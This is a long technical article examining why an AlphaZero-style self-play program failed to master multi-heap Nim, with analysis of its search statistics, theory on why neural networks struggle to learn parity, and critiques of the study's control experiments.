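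In the six-heap opening, [1,3,5,7,9,11], a player can win by taking two counters from the heap of three, seven or eleven. The policy network gave a probability of 92.8 percent to taking them from the heap of three, but less than 0.7 percent to each of the other two winning moves. It gave higher probabilities to some losing moves, such as 4.0 percent to taking the single counter from the first heap. The value network rated the winning move at 0.56, showing less confidence than on five heaps.

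A player who knows the nim-sum would see three equally good moves here. The lopsided priors don't prove that the network hadn't learned the rule, because a player needs only one winning move, and training tends to reinforce whichever move the search already prefers. But we would also expect them from a program that had memorized an opening. Every self-play game begins from the same position, so each network's starting board had come up tens of thousands of times in its games.

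### A winning move with nine visits in four million

The position [1,3,5,5,9] arises from the five-heap opening if the first player makes the losing move of taking two counters from the heap of seven. A champion moving first never reaches it, but the program could easily face it when moving second.

The two 5s cancel, 1 ⊕ 3 = 2 and 2 ⊕ 9 = 11, so the nim-sum is 11. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, reducing it to 9 ⊕ 11 = 2. The policy network gave by far the highest probability to taking eight, which leaves [1,3,5,5,1]. The opponent then wins by removing the heap of three.

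Zhou and Riis report the share of simulations that the search gave the winning move, which falls from 1.56 percent after 64 simulations to 0.00021 percent after more than four million. These shares amount to one visit in the shortest search and about nine in the longest, so the search barely explored the move at all, rather than gradually turning away from it as the falling percentages might suggest.

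| Simulations | Share for the winning move | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | about 9 |

We can estimate the search's exploration bonus for trying the move again. The move's prior was at most about 0.2 percent, since three losing moves besides the favourite had priors of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 percent. With the constants printed in the study, the bonus after 65,536 simulations and one visit to the move was at most about 0.44. If the value network wrongly rated the position after the move close to -1, adding the bonus would give a score of around -0.5 or lower. The search would then return to the move only if every other move scored lower.

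Every other move loses, so a good enough search would eventually rate them all near -1. But the search must first find the opponent's winning replies, and it can neglect those for the same reason it neglected the winning move at the root. Such errors deeper in the tree probably kept the ratings of some losing moves too high.

Only 2,880 positions can follow from [1,3,5,5,9], counting the position itself. The search ran more than 1,400 simulations for each of them. A program working backwards from the empty board would classify them all almost instantly.

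### A position where the search recovers

Zhou and Riis analyzed the six-heap position [1,3,3,5,4,10]. The 3s cancel, and so do 1, 5 and 4, since 1 ⊕ 5 = 4. The nim-sum is therefore 10, and the only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten.

The policy network again preferred losing moves, all of them from that same heap.

| Counters taken from the heap of ten | Prior | Value for the player moving | Correct result |
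|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.4% | -0.99 | loss |
| 2 | 12.6% | -0.97 | loss |
| 4 | 10.1% | -0.99 | loss |
| 9 | 7.5% | 0.62 | loss |

The value network correctly rejected the first three moves but was badly wrong about the fourth. That move takes nine counters and leaves one, which makes the nim-sum 1. The opponent can then win by taking one counter from any heap with an odd number of counters, which brings the nim-sum to zero. The position after the fourth move differs from the one after the winning move by a single symbol in the network's input.

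The winning move received three visits in the first 64 simulations and no more by 1,024. By 65,536 simulations, it had about 35,200 visits, or 53.7 percent, and after more than four million it had 99.1 percent. Zhou and Riis attribute the recovery to priors that were less extreme than on [1,3,5,5,9], where one losing move had 97.4 percent of the prior probability. The search could therefore explore other moves more, and it ran enough simulations to show that taking nine counters was a mistake.

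The recovery came far too late to help in training, though. The search overturned the wrong choice somewhere between 1,024 and 65,536 simulations, which is 17 to about 1,100 times the 60 simulations per move that the program used in training on six heaps. A search of about 60 simulations visited the winning move only three times, so if this position came up in self-play, the search would probably train the policy network to give that move a probability of about 5 percent.

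### The seven-heap opening

On the seven-heap starting board, [1,3,5,7,9,11,13], the networks failed differently. The policy network favoured wrong moves only weakly. Its four highest priors, between 3.88 and 4.37 percent, all went to losing moves from the heap of five, but they were only about twice the 2.04 percent that an even split would give each of the 49 legal moves. The value network rated the resulting positions as almost exactly balanced.

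With so little guidance, the search had to find the answer mostly by brute force. Four million simulations are roughly enough to try every sequence of four moves once, but a random game on this board lasts about 16 moves. Sequences that short rarely reach the end of the game, where the result is certain. Before that point, the search can compare sequences only by the value network's estimates, which are near zero.

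The study labels the heaps *a* to *g*, so *e3* means taking three counters from the fifth heap. In this notation, the three winning moves listed earlier are *e3*, *f7* and *g11*.

After 4,194,304 simulations, *f7* had 1.15 percent of the visits, or about 48,000, and *g11* had 0.65 percent, or about 27,000. An even split would have given each about 86,000. The search tried both moves thousands of times without identifying them as wins, whereas the winning move on [1,3,5,5,9] got very few visits.

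The figures for shorter searches are erratic. *g11* had one visit after 64 simulations but none after 256. A visit count can't fall as a search continues, so Zhou and Riis must have run the searches separately, with some randomness in each. They print 0.17 percent for *f7* after 256 simulations, which is less than half a visit and presumably a misprint.

As noted earlier, the table in the sixth version of the preprint lists the third winning move as *e7* when it should be *e3*. If only the label is wrong, *e3* received 0.38 percent of the search's visits in the longest run, and the search missed all three winning moves. If the figures really are for *e7*, they describe a losing move, and *Impartial Games* gives no visit count for *e3*. The published figures would then show that the search missed two of the three winning moves, but not whether it found *e3*.

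## Why parity is hard to learn from examples

Zhou and Riis attribute the learner's failures to parity. Neural networks can have trouble with parity in three ways. A network may be unable to compute parity with any weights. It may be able to compute parity, but only with weights that training doesn't find. Or training may find weights that work on strings of one length but fail on longer ones. The Nim program's network could represent parity, and the program always played on a board of fixed size, so the second problem is the most relevant.

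### Small networks can compute parity

A network with four simple units can compute the parity of four bits. Let *c* be the number of 1s, and let *r*(*x*) be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. (A unit that applies this function is a *ReLU*, the most common kind.) Then

*r*(*c*) - 2*r*(*c* - 1) + 2*r*(*c* - 2) - 2*r*(*c* - 3)

equals 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as *c* goes from 0 to 4. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a similar construction for any number of bits. It needs one unit more than there are bits, and the weights stay modest in size. Small fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, but that limit doesn't apply to units that can add.

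The network computes parity correctly for every four-bit string but fails on a string of five 1s, for which the formula above gives -1 instead of 1. An LSTM can avoid this problem by flipping one bit of memory at every 1, which works for strings of any length.

An experiment in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) shows that a deep network able to represent parity may still fail to learn it. The researchers set the network's weights by hand so that it computed parity exactly, then added random noise to the weights and trained the network. Training brought the error back to zero when the noise was small, but the error stayed high with more noise, so training could find the solution only from a starting point close to it.

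### What one hidden bit does

Take four bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and hide the last one.

| Visible bits | Parity if the hidden bit is 0 | Parity if the hidden bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the two possible values of the hidden bit give opposite answers, so someone who knows three of the four bits can do no better than chance. The same is true of someone who knows 99 bits out of 100. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis call this the *statistical neutrality* of parity, citing Chris Thornton's 1996 paper "Parity: the problem that won't go away". Learning usually starts from weak hints, such as a feature that is slightly more common when the answer is yes, but an incomplete string gives no hint about its parity.

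Zhou and Riis contrast Nim with chess. If part of a chessboard is covered, the visible pieces still give some information about who is winning. They give a heuristic argument that covering even a few counters in Nim typically leaves "zero correlation" between the visible part and the correct evaluation.

The claim is too strong for Nim as a whole. Suppose we cover the heap of one on the five-heap board, so we can't tell whether its counter is still there. The other four heaps have 1,920 possible arrangements. In 384 of them (20 percent), the winner depends on whether the hidden counter is there. In the rest, the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 2 or more, which a single counter can't cancel, so the player to move is winning either way.

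The opening board is one of these cases, since [3,5,7,9] has a nim-sum of 8. The only winning move is to take all nine counters from the heap of nine if the hidden counter is there, or eight of them if it is gone. So a missing detail can make it impossible to choose the winning move even when the position can still be judged correctly.

*Impartial Games* also contains a more general argument about learning from examples. There are 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 16 four-bit strings. After ten different examples, 64 of these assignments still fit, and for any other string, 32 of them give a 0 and 32 give a 1. The examples alone therefore provide no reason to prefer parity. But this is true of every rule, including those that networks learn easily, so it can't explain why parity is harder to learn than the others. That explanation has to come from how training works.

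### Why the gradient carries so little signal

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. At each step, the program calculates the *gradient*, which is the set of rates at which the error would change as each weight increased, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If the gradient is nearly the same whatever the target function is, following it can't lead to the target.

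In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved that this happens when the target is the parity of a secret subset of the bits. With *d* bits, there are 2^*d* possible targets, one for each subset. The learner receives uniformly random strings with their correct labels and must identify which target produced the labels.

Their proof uses the fact that any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. Let *h*(*x*) be the target's label for the string *x*, written as 1 or -1, and let *g*(*x*) be the rate at which the network's output on *x* changes with one weight. If training minimizes the squared error, the gradient for that weight depends on the target only through the average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*) over all strings. This average measures how closely *g* matches *h*.

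Because the parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, *g* can't match many of them well. If we square this average for every possible target and add up the results, the total can't exceed the average of *g*². Shared among 2^*d* targets, that leaves very little for each. Combining all the weights gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ *G*² / 2^*d*

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, 2^*d* is about a billion, so changing the target typically changes the gradient by no more than about *G*/33,000. The bound has the same form for every network architecture.

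Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this in practice, using a network with one hidden layer of 10*d* units. Learning became harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

The examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset. As Shoshani and Shamir note, each labelled string gives a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from a number of examples proportional to *d*. For 30 bits, a few dozen examples are enough, so the difficulty comes from learning by gradients.

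Even so, the theorem doesn't prove that every gradient method fails, because it concerns the gradient averaged over all strings, while programs in practice use gradients from small batches of examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on individual examples. Shoshani and Shamir cite later work in which specially designed networks learn any parity this way, in effect by Gaussian elimination, but they describe those designs as contrived.

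### The parity of the whole string

The units digit of the nim-sum always depends on every counter, so it involves no secret subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their theorem, noting that a suitable LSTM can solve it. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, wrongly cite the theorem as showing that no neural network can learn parity from gradients once the strings are moderately long.

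But ordinary networks do have trouble with the full parity, and Shoshani and Shamir tried to explain why. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random starting weights, trained on uniformly random strings by gradient descent with a little noise added at each step. They proved that for any fixed parity of *k* bits, if *k* is large enough, the trained network's correlation with the target almost certainly stays below *e*^(-*k*/18). To avoid this, the number of steps, or another quantity such as the number of units, would have to grow exponentially with *k*.

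In their explanation, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the bits and responds if the sum passes a threshold. At the start of training the weights are random, and the strings that trigger a unit are almost evenly split between odd and even parity, so there is almost no useful signal for adjusting its weights.

Equal weights would be better, because having a majority of 1s is correlated with parity. Four of the eight three-bit strings have a majority of 1s, and three of those four (011, 101 and 110) have even parity. This kind of imbalance shrinks only slowly as strings get longer. But random starting weights are hardly ever close to equal, and without a signal the added noise moves them at random.

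The theorem is too weak to cover boards as small as those in the Nim study. The seven-heap board has 49 counters, and for 49 bits the guaranteed probability of failure drops to zero after about 13 training steps. A guarantee for a million steps would need strings of at least about 250 bits. The proof also uses a simplified measure of error. Shoshani and Shamir leave standard stochastic gradient descent and other architectures as open problems, but they conjecture that parity is hard for a very wide range of architectures.

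### When only some of the bits count

Much of the theory concerns *sparse* parities, where the parity depends on only *k* of the *n* bits and the learner has to find out which. There are 18,424 ways to choose three bits out of 49, and about 8.2 billion ways to choose ten.

According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), a number of examples proportional to *k* log *n* is enough to identify the relevant bits. But researchers believe that any method that tolerates a fixed share of wrong labels needs computing time that grows like *n*^(*ck*) for some constant *c*, which is not much faster than trying every subset. For standard fully connected networks, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that the number of training steps grows at least as fast as *n*^(*k*-1), so each extra relevant bit multiplies this minimum by roughly *n*. One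 variant of gradient descent needs far fewer steps, but its batch size must grow roughly like *n*^(*k*-1).

Parity remains a standard hard case for networks that must answer without first producing intermediate results. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (September 2026) used parity to test a method that trains a network to produce such results.

These estimates don't settle how hard the full parity is, because there is only one way to choose all 49 bits out of 49.

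Transformers, the type of network used in language models, have *attention heads*, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved that gradient descent can train *k* heads to pick out the *k* relevant bits of a sparse parity. The transformer needs a number of trainable weights proportional to *k*, whereas an ordinary feed-forward network needs a number at least proportional to *n*. If the heads can't change during training, the transformer fails unless the number of heads or the size of its other weights grows with *n*.

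The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to learning parity in practice. The output layer, which converts the number of 1s into odd or even, starts with the correct weights, so training only has to find the relevant bits. Each training step uses the gradient over all 2^*n* possible strings. The guaranteed progress per step also shrinks in proportion to 1/2^*n*, so for 49 bits the guarantee could require a quadrillion steps or more. Training might be much faster, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

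### Easier examples

Parity gets easier when 1s are rare. Suppose each bit of a ten-bit string is 1 with a probability of 10 percent. If the first bit is 1, the total is odd with a probability of 57 percent, and if it is 0, with a probability of 43 percent. A single bit now gives a hint. In general, when each of *n* bits is 1 with probability *p*, the two probabilities are

½ (1 ± (1 - 2*p*)^(*n*-1))

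and both equal one half when *p* is one half. With 49 bits, a hint of the same size requires *p* to be about 2 percent, or one 1 per string on average.

Other changes to the examples can help too. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can teach a network with one hidden layer a sparse parity if the strings come from a particular mixture of two distributions. The mixture makes the relevant bits easier to detect, so its designer has to know which bits those are. The proof also requires an odd number of relevant bits.

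In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that a *curriculum* that starts with sparse strings and only later uses the whole dataset has an advantage over standard training. Their proof is for a network trained one layer at a time with a specially chosen measure of error.

Self-play in Nim may provide some of this help automatically. Every game goes from a full board to an empty one, so the training data include many positions with few counters left. Zhou and Riis noticed this in 2023 and used it to design an experiment on wrong labels.

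### Wrong labels

The results so far mostly assume correct labels. Labels from self-play are often wrong, because a later mistake can change who wins the game.

Suppose the heaps are [1,2]. The player to move can win by taking one counter from the heap of two, which leaves two equal heaps. If the player takes both counters from that heap instead, the opponent takes the last one and wins, and the program records [1,2] as lost for the player to move.

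Zhou and Riis wanted to know how many wrong labels a network can tolerate and still learn parity. Self-play has too many other sources of variation to isolate this effect, so they trained a single-layer LSTM directly to classify strings of 20 to 100 symbols by whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Every batch mixed sparse and dense strings, which they call a latent curriculum. Training lasted up to 7.5 million steps with 128 strings each, and they repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a run as a success if the network's accuracy on test data exceeded 95 percent.

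With correct labels, more runs failed as the strings became longer, and the successful ones tended to need more steps. Zhou and Riis then made a proportion *ρ* of the labels wrong. To imitate a program whose play improves, they reduced this proportion as the network's accuracy *x* increased:

*ρ* = *ρ*₀ if *x* is at most 0.5, and *ρ* = 2*ρ*₀(1 - *x*) otherwise.

For example, if 20 percent of the labels are wrong at the start, 10 percent are wrong when the network reaches 75 percent accuracy, and 4 percent are wrong when it reaches 90 percent.

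The network succeeded on strings of length 20 even when 45 percent of the labels were wrong at the start, but on strings of length 100 it failed when more than about 5 percent were wrong. Zhou and Riis don't report how far the failed runs fell short of 95 percent accuracy, so some may still have done much better than guessing.

If 5 percent of labels are wrong at random, each wrong label cancels out a correct one on average, and 90 percent of the signal remains. Such a small loss could determine whether training on strings of length 100 succeeded, which suggests that training was already close to failing without the wrong labels.

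Early self-play can produce far more than 5 percent wrong labels, as happened in the single heap with random players, but those errors become rarer towards the end of the game. The experiment didn't reproduce this pattern, and Zhou and Riis didn't measure the proportion of wrong labels in actual Nim training. They also justify the experiment's design by saying that Nim positions resemble a latent curriculum, but later argue that real self-play would be harder because it doesn't provide one.

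Wrong labels generally don't stop AlphaZero-style programs, since the labels improve as the program does, and some noise can even help exploration. Parity may be different because it is statistically neutral, meaning that averaging over similar strings cancels it out. In chess, a network can learn what a queen is worth by averaging over many games, even badly played ones.

### Parity in the Nim program's input

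The Nim program's input has one symbol for each counter, so finding the units digit of the nim-sum is a parity problem on 25 bits with five heaps, 36 with six and 49 with seven.

Working out the higher digits also requires counting within each heap. A heap adds a 1 to the twos column if it has 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 or 11 counters. The effect of removing a counter depends on the heap's size. Going from three counters to two changes only the units digit (11 becomes 10), while going from eight to seven changes all four digits (1000 becomes 0111).

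A program that reads the board from left to right can calculate the nim-sum by tracking the nim-sum of the heaps it has finished and the number of counters so far in the current heap. On the seven-heap board, this requires up to 16 × 14 = 224 memory states, compared with two for simple parity. To choose a move, the program also needs the size of the heap it will reduce.

The labels are also less informative than in the parity experiments, where each one gives the answer to a single parity problem. In Nim, even a correct label shows only whether all the digits of the nim-sum are zero, so if a position is winning, the learner can't tell from the label which digits are 1.

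Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a task with a similar two-stage structure. They gave a network several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. One version was trained using only the final answer, and another also had labels for the individual images. The version with the extra labels learned much faster. With larger numbers of images, the version without them made no progress in 20,000 training steps, even though the other was trained for only 2,500. The Nim program also has to learn from the result alone both how to count heaps and how to combine the counts.

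### Recurrent networks that learned parity

There is also good evidence that recurrent networks such as LSTMs can learn parity. Zhou and Riis trained an LSTM with only 16 units to compute it perfectly on uniformly random strings of length 20. They also describe the results of an OpenAI challenge, in which an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of length 50 but succeeded with the same number of strings when their lengths varied from 1 to 50. The short strings may have helped the network learn to flip its memory at each 1, a rule that also works on longer strings. In other work they cite, recurrent networks computed parity on strings of up to 100 bits after training that discouraged them from depending on the order of the bits.

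*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) tested networks on strings longer than those they had trained on. Recurrent networks could solve *regular* tasks, which include parity and need only a fixed amount of memory, but transformers failed on them. LSTMs could also solve some harder tasks that involve counting. Calculating the nim-sum on a board of fixed size is a regular task too, but it needs many more memory states than parity, and the paper did not test it.

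LSTMs have learned parity from correctly labelled strings of up to 50 bits, about the number of counters on the seven-heap board. Given this evidence, Zhou and Riis make too strong a claim in *Impartial Games* when they attribute the plateau on seven heaps to the networks' "inherent inability" to evaluate Nim positions reliably. The Nim program had a harder function to learn, many wrong labels and much less data. It trained on an estimated 800,000 seven-heap positions, while a single run of the parity experiment could use up to 960 million strings.

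## Do the control experiments show that parity is the cause?

The program's poor results on larger boards could come from parity, wrong labels, too little training or an unsuitable network. Zhou and Riis tried to narrow down the cause with two control experiments on the five-heap board. They replaced the neural networks with lookup tables in the first experiment, and in the second they kept the networks but changed the rules so that parity no longer mattered.

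### Lookup tables instead of networks

A lookup table has a separate entry for every position, so what the program learns about one position has no effect on any other. For each of the 3,840 positions, the tables held a probability for every move and a single value. The probabilities started out equal and the values started at zero. After a search, the program moved the position's probabilities part of the way towards the search's move shares:

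new entry = (1 - *η*) × old entry + *η* × search result

The learning rate *η* is a number between 0 and 1. The program updated the values in the same way, and Zhou and Riis kept all the other settings from the original experiment.

Both tables became more accurate as the program visited more positions, ending at about 80 percent. For choosing moves, this was about twice the accuracy of the policy network. Zhou and Riis conclude in *Impartial Games* that AlphaZero struggles on this board because its networks have difficulty learning parity, not because of its training method.

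The result does support the second half of that conclusion. With 50 simulations per move and about 50,000 games, self-play and search can find good moves in most five-heap positions, as long as the program doesn't have to generalize from one position to another.

The table's success is much weaker evidence about parity. A table memorizes an answer for each position and doesn't learn parity either, so it would also beat the network at any other rule that this network found hard. Tables are a standard method for small boards. In Rhodes College's *Project 4*, a programming exercise, students use one to learn three-heap Nim by Q-learning, a simpler method that estimates the worth of each move from repeated play. The five-heap tables contain 3,840 × 26 = 99,840 numbers, at least as many as the network has weights.

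The value results fit the parity explanation less well. To judge a position, a network has to know whether every digit of the nim-sum is zero, so parity should hinder the value network as much as the policy network. But Zhou and Riis report that the value table and the value network did about equally well, and they infer that values are easier to generalize than moves. The scores are too ambiguous to support that inference. The network scored 90 percent, the same as always answering "winning" would, and the table scored only 80 percent. Unvisited positions also kept a value of zero, which is neither positive nor negative. If Zhou and Riis counted these as errors, the table's score may largely reflect how many positions it had visited.

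The two programs may also have learned from different targets. The value network learned from the results of games, but Zhou and Riis describe the value table's targets as coming from the search. If they meant this literally, the comparison changed the targets as well as the network.

They ran this control only on five heaps, where the original learner did best, and not on six or seven, where its accuracy collapsed. Tables for the seven-heap board would need about 32 million numbers (645,120 × 50), which any desktop computer can hold. But 50,000 games would provide only about 1.2 training positions per entry, so many entries would stay blank, and many others would depend on one short search and one unreliable result. If the tables failed as badly as the networks, lack of data could explain the collapse without parity, whereas success would point to the networks as the cause.

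### A partisan version of Nim

In the other control, Zhou and Riis divided the heaps between the players. Player 1 may take counters only from the heaps of one, five and nine, and player 2 only from the heaps of three and seven. A player with no counters left to take loses.

The best strategy is to take one counter at a time. This gives a player with *m* counters *m* moves, the most possible, because players can remove only their own counters and must remove at least one each turn. If the player to move has *m* counters and the opponent has *n*, the player to move wins when *m* is greater than *n*. If the totals are equal, the player to move runs out first and loses.

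Player 1 starts with 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 counters and player 2 with 3 + 7 = 10, so player 1 wins with good play no matter who starts. When moving first, player 1 needs only 11 turns and has four counters to spare, so any first move that takes five counters or fewer still wins.

| | Ordinary Nim, five heaps | Partisan version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal first moves | 25 | 15 |
| Winning first moves | 1 | 11 |
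| What decides the winner | the nim-sum | the larger total |
| A perfect strategy | depends on every heap | take one counter from any heap you own |

Within ten training iterations, or about 1,000 games, the policy network learned to favor taking a single counter. Zhou and Riis report that in the position [1,3,5,5,2], it gave 93 percent probability to the three moves that take one counter when player 1 was to move, and 83 percent to the two such moves when player 2 was to move. Each player has eight counters in this position, so whoever is to move loses against perfect play. Taking one counter still gives the best chance of winning, because the opponent must then take exactly one counter on every turn to keep the win.

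Zhou and Riis see the contrast with ordinary Nim as evidence that parity is the main bottleneck. The new rules remove parity, but they also remove almost everything else that makes Nim hard. The policy network can ignore the board and give the same high score to every move that takes one counter, because the program rules out the illegal ones.

Early training data are also much better in the partisan game. Even when both players move at random, player 1 wins about 73 percent of the games it starts, so the results favour the player who should win from the beginning of training. In ordinary Nim, random players split their games evenly from any position with at least one heap of two or more.

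Splitting the heaps more evenly would leave less room for error in the partisan game. If player 1 owned the heaps of one, five and seven (13 counters) and player 2 owned the heaps of three and nine (12 counters), player 1 would have to take exactly one counter on every turn to win. But a network could still play perfectly by always taking one counter, whatever the position.

### A control that would isolate parity

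A better control would keep Nim's rules and vary the number of heaps. With two heaps, a position is losing exactly when the heaps are equal, so the learner only has to compare two numbers instead of calculating parity across many heaps. The other difficulties remain: every winning position has exactly one winning move, one mistake gives the opponent a winning position, and the results of games between random players give no information about who would have won with perfect play.

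Two heaps of 59 and 63 counters have 60 × 64 = 3,840 possible positions, the same number as the study's five-heap board. Six heaps of three counters have 4,096. On the six-heap board, each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of six bits, but winning moves are easy to find by luck, since about three of the nine legal moves win in an average winning position. On the two-heap board, only one of the 122 legal first moves wins. If the learner mastered the two large heaps but failed on the six small ones, that would be strong evidence that parity is the cause. If it failed on both, or only on the two large heaps, another cause would have to be involved.

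The two-heap input would have 123 symbols instead of 23, and length alone can make an input harder for an LSTM to process. Two heaps of 13 and 15 counters would match the 29 symbols of the five-heap board but would have only 224 positions. Running lookup tables on each board as well would show how much of any failure came from the networks.

In *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM* (2022), the logician Harvey Friedman had suggested starting with small boards and increasing first the number of heaps, then their maximum size. He assumed that a program would learn the two-heap strategy very quickly. Zhou and Riis instead increased both together, from five heaps of up to nine counters to seven heaps of up to 13.

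### Too little training or too little search

The program played roughly a thousandth as many games as AlphaZero played at chess, and Zhou and Riis don't report a longer run. On five heaps, the value network's accuracy rose throughout the 500 iterations, so more training might have improved it further. They do address the amount of search by using more simulations on larger boards and running the four-million-simulation search that failed on the seven-heap opening.

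Neither test settles whether parity is the cause. Training increased only as much as the number of legal moves did. The long search used networks trained on short searches, so it can't show what they would have learned from longer ones. Training with, say, 1,000 simulations per move on six heaps would be a direct test.

Zhou and Riis also argue that the networks were learning something, because their training errors fell even on seven heaps. They infer that the seven-heap networks memorized positions that came up often in self-play without learning the rule behind them. If so, the networks should do much better on positions from their own games than on randomly drawn ones. Zhou and Riis don't report accuracy separately for the two kinds of positions.

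AlphaZero's policy network can play poorly without search for reasons unrelated to parity. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played optimally with search but considerably worse when it chose moves from the policy network alone. The paper's explanation is that search can play well with a mediocre policy, so training never forces the network to learn a general rule. A modified program, VISA-VIS, also played optimally with search and learned a much stronger policy network. This explanation fits the five-heap results, where the AlphaZero-style program found the winning opening but its policy network did poorly across all positions. It doesn't explain the seven-heap results, where search failed too.

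### The network and its input

Swapping two heaps in Nim doesn't change who wins, but the LSTM reads them in order and has to learn this from examples. Zhou and Riis acknowledge the mismatch and suggest trying networks that ignore order. They add that such networks also have trouble with parity, and they leave testing them to future work.

This could matter a lot, because there are far fewer positions if those that differ only in the order of their heaps count as one.

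| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions as the LSTM sees them | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Positions if order is ignored | 728 | 3,876 | 21,318 |
| Estimated training positions for each, ignoring order | 690 | 170 | 38 |

Sorting the heaps by size before feeding them to the network would achieve this reduction. The six-heap game would then have about as many distinct positions as the LSTM was given on five heaps. On seven heaps, the program would have about 38 training positions for each distinct one instead of 1.2. A network that ignores heap order would still have to learn parity, so if it did well on seven heaps with the same number of games, parity could not have been the main obstacle.

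Zhou and Riis defend showing each heap as a row of counters by pointing out that the program quickly learned partisan Nim with the same input. This is weak evidence, because a perfect policy for partisan Nim can ignore the board. A better reason for the format is that binary input reveals part of the solution. Shipman (2017), in *NIM/Deep Learning*, calls it "cheating" to give the network the individual bits.

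Binary input doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) found that a network given binary heap sizes and perfect labels chose a winning move only about 8 percent of the time on a 20-heap board. Most models in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) also did badly without self-play, predicting the best move less than 20 percent of the time in games with 5 to 15 heaps. Those models read written records of the moves, so they also had to keep track of what was left in each heap.

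Small networks can represent perfect play on small boards, although Zhou and Riis repeatedly describe the obstacle as a "representational bottleneck". *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) presents a network with 4,323 hand-set parameters that plays three-heap Nim perfectly with up to seven counters per heap. It wins from all 448 winning positions, whatever the opponent does. On boards of this size, at least, the difficulty is finding suitable weights by training.

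### Tuning and untested variants

Zhou and Riis report that adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the exploration constant) is "largely ineffective" against these difficulties. But they also write that the exploration constant "significantly impacted performance on Nim". They first tried fixed values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which performed poorly, and then switched to MuZero's formula with *c*₁ = 0.25.

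They credit the formula's more sophisticated balance between exploring new moves and following good ones. But in such short searches the formula hardly differs from a fixed value, so the improvement probably came from the smaller number. The improvement also makes 0.25 less likely to be a misprint for MuZero's 1.25, because 1.25 lies between two values that had done badly. If a smaller number helped, the objection that the program simply needed a larger exploration bonus is weaker, at least with everything else unchanged.

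The other tuning, of the noise parameter and the network's size, was modest, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the rejected settings. This shows that a few adjustments didn't produce expert play, but it doesn't show that no amount of tuning could.

Zhou and Riis concede much of this in their limitations section. They write that a full investigation would vary the architecture, the representation and the training schedule, and that they do not aim to "definitively prove an empirical impossibility". They are less careful in their concluding remarks, where they describe a vicious cycle that makes expert mastery "impossible" on boards of 50 or more heaps, although the largest board they trained on had seven. Queen Mary University of London describes the results more modestly, as helping to map where current methods can struggle.

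To answer the objection that their program might just be a poor imitation of AlphaZero, they point to Leela Chess Zero, a heavily trained open-source counterpart. In a chess position built to mimic a small Nim-like game, its policy network gave the highest prior to a losing move, but its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search found that move after a few simulations.

Zhou and Riis also did not test newer versions of AlphaZero, such as Gumbel AlphaZero (2022), which selects a varied set of candidate moves at the root and divides the simulations among them. It was designed to improve the policy even with very few simulations, provided the value estimates are accurate. That might help in a position such as [1,3,5,5,9], where the ordinary search almost never tried the winning move. It would help less on seven heaps, where the value network gave the search almost no useful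 information.

### Independent tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the AlphaZero experiments on Nim, or a technical critique of the study under their own name. Riis mentions a "controversy" around the results in the abstract of *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), but doesn't say who was involved.

The closest outside test came before the study, in 2017, when John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained two kinds of network to calculate the nim-sum from correct examples, with up to ten heaps written as five-bit binary numbers. In a message that Shipman quotes, Schulman wrote that both learned it "straightforwardly", though one took five times as long as the other. He saw "no fundamental reason" why self-play wouldn't work with a network that could approximate the nim-sum, but he expected it to need a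 huge number of samples. A failed run of 50,000 games is consistent with that prediction.

Riis has since become more cautious about the cause. In the 2024 abstract, he wrote that his theory of what certain shallow networks can compute "validates and explains" the experimental results. In the retitled 2026 revision, he writes that identifying the mechanisms that explain the failures in ordinary training "requires separate experiments".

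## Changes that make the winning rule easier to compute

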